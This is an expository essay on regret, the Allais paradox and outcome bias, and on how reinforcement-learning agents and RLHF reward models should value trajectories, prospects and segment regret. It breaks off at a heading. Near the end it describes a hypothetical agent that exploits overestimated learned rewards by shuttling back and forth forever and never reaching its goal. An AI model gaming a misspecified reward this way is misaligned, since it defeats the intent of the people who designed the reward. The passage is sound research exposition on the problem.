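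However, the measure equals the difference between the two wheels' totals, (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂), unless one wheel's worse result beats the other's better one. Suppose the first wheel wins 200 or loses 50, and the second wins 50 or loses 50. The measure is 250 − 100 = 150, and the totals, 150 and 0, also differ by 150. Someone who felt no regret but paid too little attention to the odds would also favour the wheel with the higher total. Researchers therefore can't use the model to distinguish people who fear regret from people who pay too little attention to the odds.

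The volunteers earned an average of 297 francs in the rounds in which they saw the results of both wheels, and only 69 in the rounds in which they saw just their own. The patients lost 110 on average and did no better with the extra information. Seeing the rejected wheel's result seems to change how healthy people choose, but it may do so by teaching them which wheels to pick. In that case regret would help people learn to earn more, unlike in the money pump, where a person pays and gets nothing in return.

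A more direct test is to tell people, before they choose, which results they will see. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues did this in 1996, with a safe gamble and a risky one that people found about equally attractive. People who knew they would learn the risky gamble's result whatever they chose were more likely to choose it. The prizes and probabilities were the same for everyone, so a utility that depends only on money can't account for the difference. A defender of expected utility can still count learning what one missed as a consequence of the choice.

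Brain imaging partly supports the findings about patients. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes a study in which activity in the medial orbitofrontal region increased with how much people had missed out on, and also when they anticipated regret. But *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* notes that no study had directly examined counterfactual thinking in patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies in the same part of the brain. It also reports that patients with prefrontal damage have fewer spontaneous thoughts about what might have been, but do as well as other people when asked specific questions. Such patients may be able to work out what they missed without dwelling on it.

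### Silver and bronze

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the Olympics. In 1995 the psychologists Medvec, Madey and Gilovich reported that students who watched television footage of the 1992 Summer Games thought bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists. They proposed that this was because silver medallists compare themselves with the winner, while bronze medallists compare themselves with whoever came fourth and got no medal.

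McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005), in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes*, argue that silver medallists are disappointed more often than bronze medallists because they expected more. They asked 26 students with no interest in sport to rate athletes' emotions in 90 clips from the 2000 Games, from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). Gold medallists averaged 7.9, silver medallists 6.6, bronze medallists 6.3 and athletes without a medal 4.3. This time silver medallists looked slightly happier than bronze medallists.

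The difference may partly be because McGraw and colleagues left out events such as boxing and basketball, where silver medalists have lost their last match and bronze medalists may have won theirs. The gap between silver and bronze medalists in the 1992 footage was also smaller without these events, although it didn't disappear.

In the 2000 clips, bronze medallists who hadn't expected any medal looked happier than silver medallists who had expected gold. Medvec, Madey and Gilovich had found no effect of expectations, but both teams relied on forecasts in the magazine *Sports Illustrated*, which were less accurate in 1992. Their correlation with who won silver and who won bronze was 0.25 for the 1992 Games and 0.47 for the 2000 Games. The later study was small, though, with only 14 clips of silver medallists and 10 of bronze medallists just after their events.

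Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, used software to read facial expressions in photographs from medal ceremonies between 2000 and 2016. The photographs showed 413 athletes, according to The Conversation's *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*. They found support for both explanations. *Without my medal on my mind* supports only half of the original explanation, because silver medallists looked less happy the closer they had come to gold, but bronze medallists did not seem to feel especially lucky compared with athletes who won nothing.

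The near misses are a problem for the disappointment theories described earlier, which use only a lottery's prizes and their probabilities. Two silver medallists may have had the same chance of gold before their races, but one lost by a hundredth of a second and the other by a minute. If the first is unhappier, her feelings depend on how close she came to gold as well as on how likely she had been to win it.

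In both the experiments with gambles and the photographs, how people feel about a result depends on what they might have had instead. The passenger who thinks less of a safe drive because it might have ended in a crash is reacting as many people do. But we can't infer a preference from a facial expression, since a silver medallist can look miserable on the podium and still refuse to swap medals with the bronze medallist.

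### How often people make Allais's choices

The 100-ticket lotteries come from an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. Of 75 people, 58.7% preferred L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as Allais predicted. Nobody made the opposite pair of choices, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, which would also violate independence.

John Conlisk repeated the test in 1989 using Allais's original lotteries, with imaginary prizes in the millions. Starmer and Sugden repeated it in 1991 with small sums that people could really win.

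| Experiment | People | Highest prize in 2010 dollars | Allais's choices | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | 75 | $751, imaginary | 58.7% | 0% |
| Conlisk | 236 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Starmer and Sugden | 160 | $26, real | 35.6% | 8.8% |

Carelessness would not explain these figures well, since careless people should make the opposite choices about as often. But the three experiments are not typical. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed data from 81 experiments and call the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". For example, when Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller offered small prizes in a laboratory, only 4 of 79 people violated independence in either direction with imaginary money, and 6 of 74 with real money.

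Blavatskyy and colleagues find that Allais's choices are more common when the prizes are large and imaginary. They are also more common when the two winning prizes are close in value, such as £2400 and £2500. Blavatskyy and colleagues suspect that close prizes make the choice harder and so lead to more mistakes. People from the general population violate independence more often than students do.

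People's choices also depend on how the lotteries are described. Allais's choices are less common when people see each lottery in stages, for example with one draw that decides whether the ticket is among the last 66 and another that decides the prize. This makes it easier to see that the two lotteries differ only on the first 34 tickets, which was the point of Savage's car radio example. Some people evidently find this reasoning persuasive when they see the problem this way.

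*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reviews 14,909 observations from 39 articles on the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky found when they cut the chances of winning $3000 or $4000. It finds that this reversal, too, depends on the experiment's design, and is more common when the experimenter cuts the chances by a lot and when the two prizes are close together.

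Repeating a gamble many times also makes the reversal smaller on average, but does not eliminate it as earlier research had suggested. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) found this in seven studies with 2,391 participants, reported in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*. If regret over one unlucky draw were the whole explanation, we might expect the reversal to fade as good and bad draws average out. A smaller effect fits that expectation, but it would also fit several other explanations.

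### Whether regret is the cause

Some evidence does point to regret. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* starts from the idea that if people make Allais's choices because they anticipate regret, damage to the brain regions involved should make those choices less common. Its subjects had a form of dementia that affects these regions, and they did not show the paradox. The comparison group had mild Alzheimer's disease. But frontotemporal dementia impairs emotional processing in general, so the result can't distinguish the effect of regret from that of disappointment or dread of getting nothing.

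Blavatskyy and colleagues' review reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with regret. Compared with the safer lottery, L1 raises 33 tickets to the top prize and lowers only one to nothing. When an experimenter raises and lowers equal numbers of tickets, the paradox tends to reverse, with the opposite pattern of choices becoming more common than Allais's.

Bell's formula can't produce this reversal. Suppose the safer lottery pays £1000 on 20 tickets, and the riskier one pays a larger prize h on ten of them and nothing on the other ten. The remaining 80 tickets pay £1000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The riskier lottery's score in the first choice is

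0.1ψ(h, £1000) − 0.1ψ(£1000, £0).

A person who makes the opposite choices must prefer the riskier lottery here, so ψ(h, £1000) has to be greater than ψ(£1000, £0). If the lotteries in the second choice come from separate draws, the riskier one's score there is

0.02ψ(h, £1000) + 0.08ψ(h, £0) − 0.18ψ(£1000, £0).

In regret theory a large gap counts for more than the smaller gaps that make it up combined, so ψ(h, £0) is more than twice ψ(£1000, £0). The score is therefore greater than (0.02 + 0.16 − 0.18)ψ(£1000, £0), which is zero. This person prefers the riskier lottery in both choices and so does not violate independence. If one draw decides both lotteries, the formula rules out any violation, as it did with Allais's tickets.

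Gul's theory of disappointment can't produce the reversal either, nor can Buchak's theory with the risk function used earlier. So these experiments count against all three theories as complete explanations of how people choose. They show that something else must also be affecting the choices, but they don't rule out that some people feel regret when choosing between such lotteries.

Cyclic preferences would be better evidence for regret, because theories of disappointment and risk rule them out. In 1991 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported that when people compared three lotteries two at a time, more cycles ran in the direction regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction.

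Two years later, Starmer and Sugden found a problem with earlier experiments that had seemed to support regret theory. People give a prize more weight when a table lists it in two rows instead of one, even if its total probability stays the same. Regret theory predicts no such effect, because splitting a row with probability p into two halves leaves its contribution at pψ(x, y). Experimenters who rearranged prizes to create more regret had often changed the number of rows too. When Starmer and Sugden tested the two changes separately, splitting rows had a large effect, while rearranging prizes had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

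Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo ran a more demanding test in 2015. They measured how strongly each person responded to regret, then designed lotteries that should have made that person's preferences cyclic. Few people made cyclic choices, and random error could explain the cycles that did occur.

Regret may still contribute to some violations of the axioms. Zeelenberg's experiment is some evidence that people sometimes make choices to avoid it. But experimenters who looked for patterns that regret theory predicts and its rivals don't mostly found weak effects or other explanations. These tests bear less on Bradley and Stefánsson's account of Allais's choices, because it concerns the loss of a guarantee rather than the prize each ticket would have won. Their account also doesn't predict when the paradox should reverse.

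### Choosing in stages

Hammond's argument depends on what people do in decision trees, and experimenters have also tested this. In 1998 Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden gave separate groups different versions of a problem like Kahneman and Tversky's second pair. Some groups had to decide before the first chance event, and others only after getting past it. The prizes and probabilities were the same, but the groups chose differently.

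This result is a better fit for the person who plans to gamble and then takes the sure money than for Machina's agent, who would choose the same way before and after the draw. But each person faced only one version, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, not that any individual abandoned a plan. It also doesn't show which of the two choices, if either, is the mistake.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

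In other situations, people give too little weight to what might have been. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. Everyone read about the same risks, but some learned that the operation had succeeded and others that the patient had died. People showed what psychologists call outcome bias, rating the decision more favourably when it had turned out well, although the surgeon had known the same things in both cases.

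Outcome bias would lead people to judge the driver who overtook on the blind bend less harshly after a safe arrival than after a crash, even though the risk was the same. The passenger made nearly the opposite mistake, letting the risk lower the value of a drive that ended well. The same person could make both mistakes, which is one reason to ask people separately how good the result was and how good the decision was.

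## What an artificial agent's preferences should range over

Anyone who builds an artificial agent also has to choose between judging results and judging decisions, because the agent will learn to do whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in some state of its environment, moves to a new state and receives a number called a reward. It learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its score for a trajectory is usually the sum

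r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's score is the expected value of this sum over the trajectories it might produce. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, rewards and chance events depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Some researchers have tried to find out which preferences would make this true, starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and adding others about time. They first have to decide what the preferences range over, and they disagree about whether to choose trajectories.

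### One drive, two drivers

Pitis argued in 2019 that an artificial agent's preferences should not depend on what might have happened instead. Suppose a driver overtakes a lorry safely. Judged by results, overtaking scores 5 and waiting behind the lorry scores 0, so overtaking is preferred. Judged by risk, overtaking scores −5.5 and waiting scores 0, so waiting is preferred. Someone who holds both preferences violates asymmetry, the axiom that if you prefer one option to another, you can't also prefer the second to the first.

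One could fairly object that this person has answered two questions and hasn't contradicted herself. Ranking by results, by risk, or by any fixed average of the two is asymmetric. Pitis claims only that asymmetry fails "without additional assumptions", and complains that researchers who train agents on people's preferences don't always state their assumptions.

Making the question precise still leaves his other problem. Suppose a van comes round the bend with probability 0.1. One driver would press on and crash. Another would brake, drop back behind the lorry and arrive at the usual time, which is worth 0. Before they pull out, the first driver's plan is worth −5.5 and the second driver's is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. If no van comes, their trajectories are identical. Someone who judges by what could have happened would rank this trajectory below waiting if the first driver produced it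 and above waiting if the second did, but she can't tell from the trajectory which driver it was.

Trajectories therefore work well for someone who judges by results, but lack information that someone who judges by risk needs. Policies on their own leave out the starting state. "Always overtake" may be better than "always wait" on a straight road and worse on a blind bend, so we can't rank the two until we know where the driver starts. Pitis's prospects include both the starting state and the policy.

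### Unrealised and unrealisable

A ranking of prospects might still depend on what happened before the starting state. Pitis assumes that it doesn't, and calls this assumption Markov preference. If the assumption fails, he redefines the states. Two histories lead to the same new state if they end in the same old state and the agent would rank all its policies the same way after either history. The new state contains whatever the agent needs to remember to make its choices, although there may be infinitely many new states.

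He applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries over prospects and adds three more. One ensures that the distant future matters less and less, and the other two determine how unrealised options count.

The first axiom is the irrelevance of unrealisable actions. If two policies, followed from the same state, would produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them. An action is unrealisable if it could never happen under the policy. If a van had a 1 in 10 chance of coming and didn't come, what the driver would have done about it is only unrealised, and it still affects the value of the prospect. But suppose two drivers always wait behind the lorry. Neither is ever in the wrong lane, so what each would do on meeting a van there is unrealisable. The axiom requires indifference between these drivers, even if one would have pressed on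 and the other would have braked.

Someone who cares about a driver's character could reject the axiom. A designer has less reason to, because if she thinks a steering fault might put the car in the wrong lane, she gives that event a positive probability and the axiom no longer applies. Bowling and colleagues reach the same result from a different starting point. They discuss an example from David Abel and others in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward function can score one above the other. In 2023 Pitis redefined prospects as the random processes that policies generate, which made a separate axiom unnecessary.

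The second is dynamic consistency. Pitis requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action, but doesn't require this before and after a chance event. Combined with Markov preference and independence, this requirement has much the same effect as Hammond's requirement that only what can still happen should count, though it looks weaker. Suppose two plans differ only in what the driver does if a van comes. Before the bend, the difference between their expected utilities is 0.1 times what it will be once the van has appeared, so the same plan is better at both times.

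### Where the risk counts

Let U(s, aΠ) be the utility of starting in state s, taking action a and then following policy Π. By dynamic consistency, U ranks the possible policies Π in the same way as their expected utilities from the next state, s′. Two expected utility functions that rank the same lotteries in the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. Therefore

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

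where E stands for the average over the possible next states. R shifts the zero and acts as a reward. Γ is positive, changes the unit and acts as a discount factor.

Unlike the usual fixed discount factor γ, Γ can vary with the state and action and can be greater than 1. Pitis describes preferences between paths along a cliff that seem reasonable but that no fixed discount factor can represent. There are always rewards that make the agent's best policy optimal under a fixed discount factor, but they may put inferior policies in the wrong order.

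For the driver who would press on, let R be 0 and Γ be 1 when she pulls out. The prospect is then worth −5.5. Once the road turns out to be clear, the crash no longer appears in the formula, and her utility from there is 5. Pitis values a trajectory by the sum of its discounted rewards, so the safe drive is also worth 5. His theory therefore keeps both numbers from the original example, −5.5 for the prospect and 5 for the trajectory.

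A designer who wants recklessness to lower the value of a safe drive can add a penalty for pulling out. If R is −2, the prospect is worth −7.5 and the safe drive is worth 3. But R depends only on the state and the action, so a driver who would have braked for a van gets the same penalty as one who would have pressed on, and their drives get the same score if no van comes.

### Tossing a coin once

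The hospital's kidney example shows what happens when the state leaves out part of the past. Suppose the hospital can give the kidney to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a coin and give it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. Giving it to either of them without a toss is worth 10 and ends the process. A toss causes a short delay, so its Γ is 0.95.

If the state records only that the hospital still has the kidney, the toss doesn't change the state. Tossing once and then giving the kidney away is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, less than the 10 from giving it away immediately, so the hospital doesn't toss. A reward above 0.5 for tossing would make the first toss worthwhile, but it would make every later toss worthwhile too. With a reward of 1, tossing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and nobody ever gets the kidney. Machina's mother avoided this by remembering that she had already tossed.

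Now suppose the state also records how the coin landed, and that giving the kidney to the winner of the toss is worth 11.

| What the state records | Reward for tossing | Give at once | Toss once, then give | Toss forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has the kidney | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| The hospital has the kidney | 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 20 |
| The same, and how the coin landed | 0 | 10 | 10.45 | 0 |

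In the last row, the hospital tosses the coin. If it lands heads, giving Ann the kidney is worth 11 and tossing again is worth 10.45, so Ann gets it. As Pitis points out, the procrastinator needs the same kind of memory, to know whether the one day of play is over.

However, a state that records how the coin landed doesn't record what the hospital would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose a dishonest hospital tosses the coin but intends to give Ann the kidney whatever happens. Before the toss, the recursion distinguishes the two hospitals. The honest one's plan is worth 10.45, and the dishonest one's 0.95 × (½ × 11 + ½ × 10) = 9.975. But if the coin lands heads, both hospitals give Ann the kidney, and the recursion assigns 11 to both gifts.

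The recursion also can't represent the values of the earlier observer who cared only about fairness and valued a plan at 1 if the coin decided the winner and at 0 if it didn't. In the recursion, a plan's value is a constant plus one term for what the plan does on heads and another for what it does on tails. The two fair plans must therefore have the same total value as the two unfair ones, but this observer's totals are 2 and 0. The recursion can represent the values of the observer who cared about the promise to Bob, because both totals are 1.

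It could also represent the first observer's values if the hospital had to write down its instructions before the toss and the state included them. "Ann has the kidney, and the instructions were to give it to Bob on tails" would then be a state with its own value. This is another use of Broome's redescription, and it is just as easy to overuse.

### Starting from histories instead

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) takes finite trajectories as the outcomes and defines preferences over lotteries between them. To von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms it adds memorylessness, which requires the agent to rank its possible futures the same way however it reached its current state. It derives a very similar formula, in which a trajectory's utility is the reward for its first step plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest. A stronger axiom, additivity,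 sets every multiplier to 1, so a trajectory's utility is the sum of its rewards.

They consider this simpler than Pitis's approach because it needs only one extra axiom to get the recursion, and because one can list all finite trajectories but not all combinations of a state and a policy. Their defence of independence is much like Samuelson's, except that the coin has already landed and nobody has looked at it. Like his, it won't persuade someone who values fair chances.

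Bowling and colleagues also start from histories. They show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are enough to define a reward for each step, which is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But an agent may have to remember its whole past to calculate this reward. They need their fifth axiom to make the reward depend only on the latest step. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

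In one of their examples, an agent maximises its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Chance first gives it 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then it chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If it always takes the 1, its total is either 1 or 2, which is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what chance gave it, its total is always 1, which is worth 1. So it plans to turn down a second 1 after receiving the first, because its total would have been only 1 if chance had gone the other way.

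Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of their fifth axiom and solve it by adding information to the state. If the state records the first reward, a suitable reward function can produce this behaviour, for instance by rewarding only a total of exactly 1, but it can't reproduce the agent's preferences. The agent values a guaranteed total of 2 at 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 at 1, but it values an even chance of either at 0.75, less than both. These preferences violate independence, and adding more detail to the state doesn't change that.

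In 2023 Pitis added another objection to starting from trajectories. People often consider what might have happened when they judge a trajectory, so it isn't clear that their judgments should satisfy independence. This is a reasonable doubt about people, but starting from prospects doesn't remove it, because Pitis assumes independence for prospects too, and with it that unrealised alternatives are irrelevant. In his theory, a risk matters only until it is resolved. The same is true when Bowling and colleagues rank policies by the histories they might produce. The two approaches differ less in how they score an agent than in which comparisons they treat as basic.

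### How much of the past to keep

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) lets an agent's preferences depend on the past without making the agent remember all of it. The agent can compare the same plan after different histories, such as a traumatic one and an elating one. Haskell merges two histories only if they end in the same physical state, each future plan is equally good after either one, and they remain equivalent after any further step that could follow both. This gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate its plans step by step.

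This rule keeps more of the past than Pitis's does. Suppose Ann has the kidney and no decisions remain. Pitis would merge the history in which she won a toss with the one in which she got the kidney outright, because the difference can no longer affect any choice. Haskell keeps the two histories apart if one is better than the other.

Haskell doesn't assume independence either. The agent may weight bad results more heavily than their probabilities, and the weights can depend on its history. Haskell cites a model by David Dillenberger and Kareen Rozen in which past disappointment and elation affect a person's attitude to risk. Two people with the same amount of money might then treat the next gamble differently because one has just missed a prize. The missed prize affects later choices through memory, and the agent can still be dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency requires that if one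 plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, it is at least as good now.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps independence and memorylessness but drops continuity, so an outcome can be infinitely bad. Its agent first compares options by their probability of avoiding disaster, and considers ordinary rewards only if those probabilities are equal. A driver with such preferences, for whom a crash was infinitely bad, would accept no extra risk of crashing to save time. But the driver would still give no weight to a danger once it had passed.

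Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use unrealised options to evaluate the agent but not to define its preferences. They study agents that never stop learning and can't restart their environment. As *Position* (2026) also notes, such an agent can never return to an earlier history. Bowling and Elelimy still define the agent's goal by preferences over histories, and these preferences satisfy the axioms. But they evaluate the agent by deviation regret, which is how much more reward it could have expected if it had changed its policy in a given way, averaged over the situations it actually met. If waiting at the blind bend has an expected reward of 0 and overtaking has −5.5, a driver who always overtakes there has a regret of 0 − (−5.5) = 5.5 for not waiting, whether or not a van came.

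They consider the objection that nobody can know what a different policy would have earned. They answer that one can estimate it if the agent sometimes acts at random. If the driver waits on a random tenth of her approaches to the bend, giving each of those occasions ten times the weight yields an estimate, correct on average, of what she would have earned by always waiting. They accept another objection, that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Two drivers who take different roads meet different situations, so the one with less regret isn't necessarily the better driver.

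### Asking people about prospects

The main practical weakness of prospects, as Pitis admits, is that people can't easily say which ones they prefer. An agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state, so its choices don't reveal how it would compare a cautious driver on a mountain road with a reckless one on an empty motorway. To make such comparisons meaningful, he imagines someone choosing from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. Pitis thinks the agent's designer is partly behind this veil, because she can set the agent's memory to anything she likes but doesn't control the outside world.

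This may justify the axioms, but it doesn't give researchers a question they can put to people. They can show someone a video of a drive, but not everything the driver would have done if the traffic had been different. Researchers who train agents on human preferences have instead asked people to compare single actions, whole policies, complete trajectories or pieces of trajectories. Pitis argues that all of these leave something open, so the researchers have to assume what people are comparing.

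## What people compare when they rank pieces of a trajectory

Researchers who ask people to compare pieces of trajectories usually assume that people compare their results. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a volunteer watches two short clips of an agent at work and says which she prefers. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and developers use a version of it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

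Each clip shows a segment, a piece of a trajectory that may be only a few steps long. Under the usual assumption, the volunteer compares partial returns, the sums of the rewards collected within each segment. If the partial returns are R₁ and R₂, she prefers segment 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the logistic function of the difference. The probability is 50% if the partial returns are equal, 73% if segment 1 is ahead by 1, and 98% if it is ahead by 4. People can therefore make mistakes, but they rarely prefer a segment with a much lower partial return.

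Nobody can observe the rewards the volunteer has in mind, so a computer estimates them. It starts with a guess, calculates how probable that guess makes each of her answers, and adjusts the guess until her answers as a whole are as probable as possible. An agent then learns to collect the estimated rewards.

### The gate beside the road

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think people compare something other than partial return. In their example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so if people compared partial returns, they would be equally likely to prefer either one, but hardly anyone would prefer the second.

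They propose that people compare segment regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best that could have been done from its starting state. If chance plays no part in the task,

segment regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)),

where V* is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given state. Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal.

| Segment | V*(start) | Summed reward | V*(end) | Segment regret |
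|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The probability of preferring segment 1 is now the logistic function of segment 2's regret minus segment 1's. Here the difference is 4, so 98% of answers should favour the first row.

In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, so the first car has the higher partial return.

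Both examples count against partial return, but neither shows that people think about unrealised options. Someone who just looks at the last frame and asks what will happen next would give the same answers. In the table, the whole difference in regret comes from V*(end).

Regret depends on unrealised options through V*(start). Suppose a van six steps from its destination drives two steps towards it. The segment's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. Now suppose someone opens a gate beside the starting point that puts the destination only two steps away, but the van makes the same two moves as before. It is still four steps from the destination, whether it carries on or turns back to use the gate. But V*(start) has risen to −2, so the segment's regret is now −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4.

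A second van, too far away for the gate to affect it, takes one step forward and one step back, which gives it a regret of 2. Before the gate opens, people who compare regret should prefer the first van's segment 88% of the time. After it opens, they should prefer that segment only 12% of the time, although neither van has done anything differently.

If both vans start beside the gate, V*(start) is the same for both and cancels out. The difference in regret is then

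(R₁ + V*(end₁)) − (R₂ + V*(end₂)),

which contains only the rewards so far and a forecast. In a task without chance, researchers can therefore distinguish a person who compares segments with unrealised options from one who only forecasts if they show pairs with different starting states.

### When luck plays a part

When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues score only the decision. The regret of an action is V* minus the expected total from taking that action and then doing as well as possible. On the blind bend, if the driver can't turn back once she has pulled out, overtaking has the same regret whether or not a van comes, and waiting has none. So someone who compares regret prefers waiting to overtaking safely, and is indifferent between overtaking safely and crashing.

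Segment regret assumes that everyone acts as well as possible after the segment ends. So if a driver pulled out but could still brake for a van, pulling out would have no regret, even if she would in fact have pressed on. This assumption avoids Pitis's problem of not knowing what the driver would have done.

People might not answer this way. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that results often influence people even when they mean to judge decisions.

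### A van, a sheep and 1,812 comparisons

To test the two formulas, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a town on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the drive. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1, a roadblock took away $1, and no outcome depended on chance.

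Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. These 50 were probably better than most at telling a good move from a bad one, which people must be able to do to compare regret.

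Because everyone had learned the same rewards, Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for every segment and see which predicted people's answers better. They measured each formula's error as the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one the formula gave to the answer people chose, so a lower error means better predictions.

| Prediction | Error | Typical probability of the chosen answer |
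|---|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.573 | 56% |

Segment regret does better than partial return, but not by much. No formula could score above 50% on pairs that people called equal, so these averages understate how well both formulas did on the other pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's answers still depended on how much V* had changed between the start and end of each segment, so partial return leaves out something people care about.

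Knox and colleagues also estimated the rewards from the answers alone and checked how well a van would drive if it maximised them. They scored driving at random as 0 and the best possible driving as 1. With about 180 or more comparisons, both formulas always led to scores above 0.9, though the scores with regret were nearly always slightly higher. With 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to scores above 0.9 more often.

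Regret also led to better driving when no people were involved, so better driving is weaker evidence about people than it looks. Knox and colleagues generated 100 towns and used each formula to produce its own set of artificial answers. With 30 comparisons per town, the computer learned to drive nearly perfectly in 83 towns using regret and in 73 using partial return. Answers based on regret seem to contain more useful information, whether they come from people or from a formula.

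### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. Suppose people compare every possible pair of segments infinitely many times, and more often than not prefer the one with less regret. The segments with no regret then rank highest, and these are exactly the segments in which every action was the best available. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the same segments highest, so the same actions must be best under it. The computer will therefore recover every policy that is best under the person's own rewards, though it may not recover the rewards themselves.

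Preferences based on partial return don't always reveal which action is better. In their example, a safe action yields 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, so her answers are the same for both prizes. Someone who compares regret prefers both risky results to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9.

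Knox and colleagues relate this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which also needs preferences between lotteries to measure utilities. Random mistakes could in principle provide the missing information. Under the logistic formula, people would prefer winning to the safe result 99.998% of the time if the prize were 11 and 99.988% of the time if it were 9, but that difference is too small to rely on in practice.

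A second problem remains even if people make plenty of mistakes. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in reward between two segments of equal length, but it can change what the agent should do. For example, the van should hurry to its destination if the reward for each step is -1, but it should never arrive if the reward is +1.

This happened with the human answers. Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 of the comparisons, in which both segments had the same number of moves before any drive ended. A van trained on these with partial return scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random, while one trained with regret scored 0.999. They then added pairs in which one drive ended early, to give partial return a better chance. The results above include these pairs.

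### Mistaking advantage for reward

Researchers have had a lot of success with partial return, which is odd if it fits people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation by supposing that people compare regret while the computer learns from their choices as if they compared partial return.

The computer fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's answers. If people compare regret, these numbers are the optimal advantages, which are the regrets of single actions with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. In the first example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

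The computer then treats these numbers as rewards, which does little harm if they are exact. An agent can collect at most 0 in total, and only by taking a best action every time, so the best policies remain the same. The discount factor also stops mattering. The agent no longer has to work out the distant consequences of a move, because its immediate reward already reflects them.

Estimated numbers are less safe. Suppose they are all too high by 1.5, an error that comparisons of equal length can't reveal. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step back scores −0.5, so a van can gain 1 per round trip by shuttling forever. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on how much an agent can collect on a loop back to the same state. They recommend skipping the second stage of learning and having the agent choose the action with the highest advantage. A van that did so would still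 head for the goal, because adding 1.5 to every number doesn't change which is highest.

They apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers often treat each reply as a complete task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, even though a reply affects the rest of the conversation. If raters' answers reflect advantages, developers don't need this assumption, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. But this reinterprets an existing training method, and the method's success doesn't show what the raters had in mind. Raters usually compare replies to the same prompt, so both segments start in the same state and V*(start) cancels.

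### Forecasts that may be wrong

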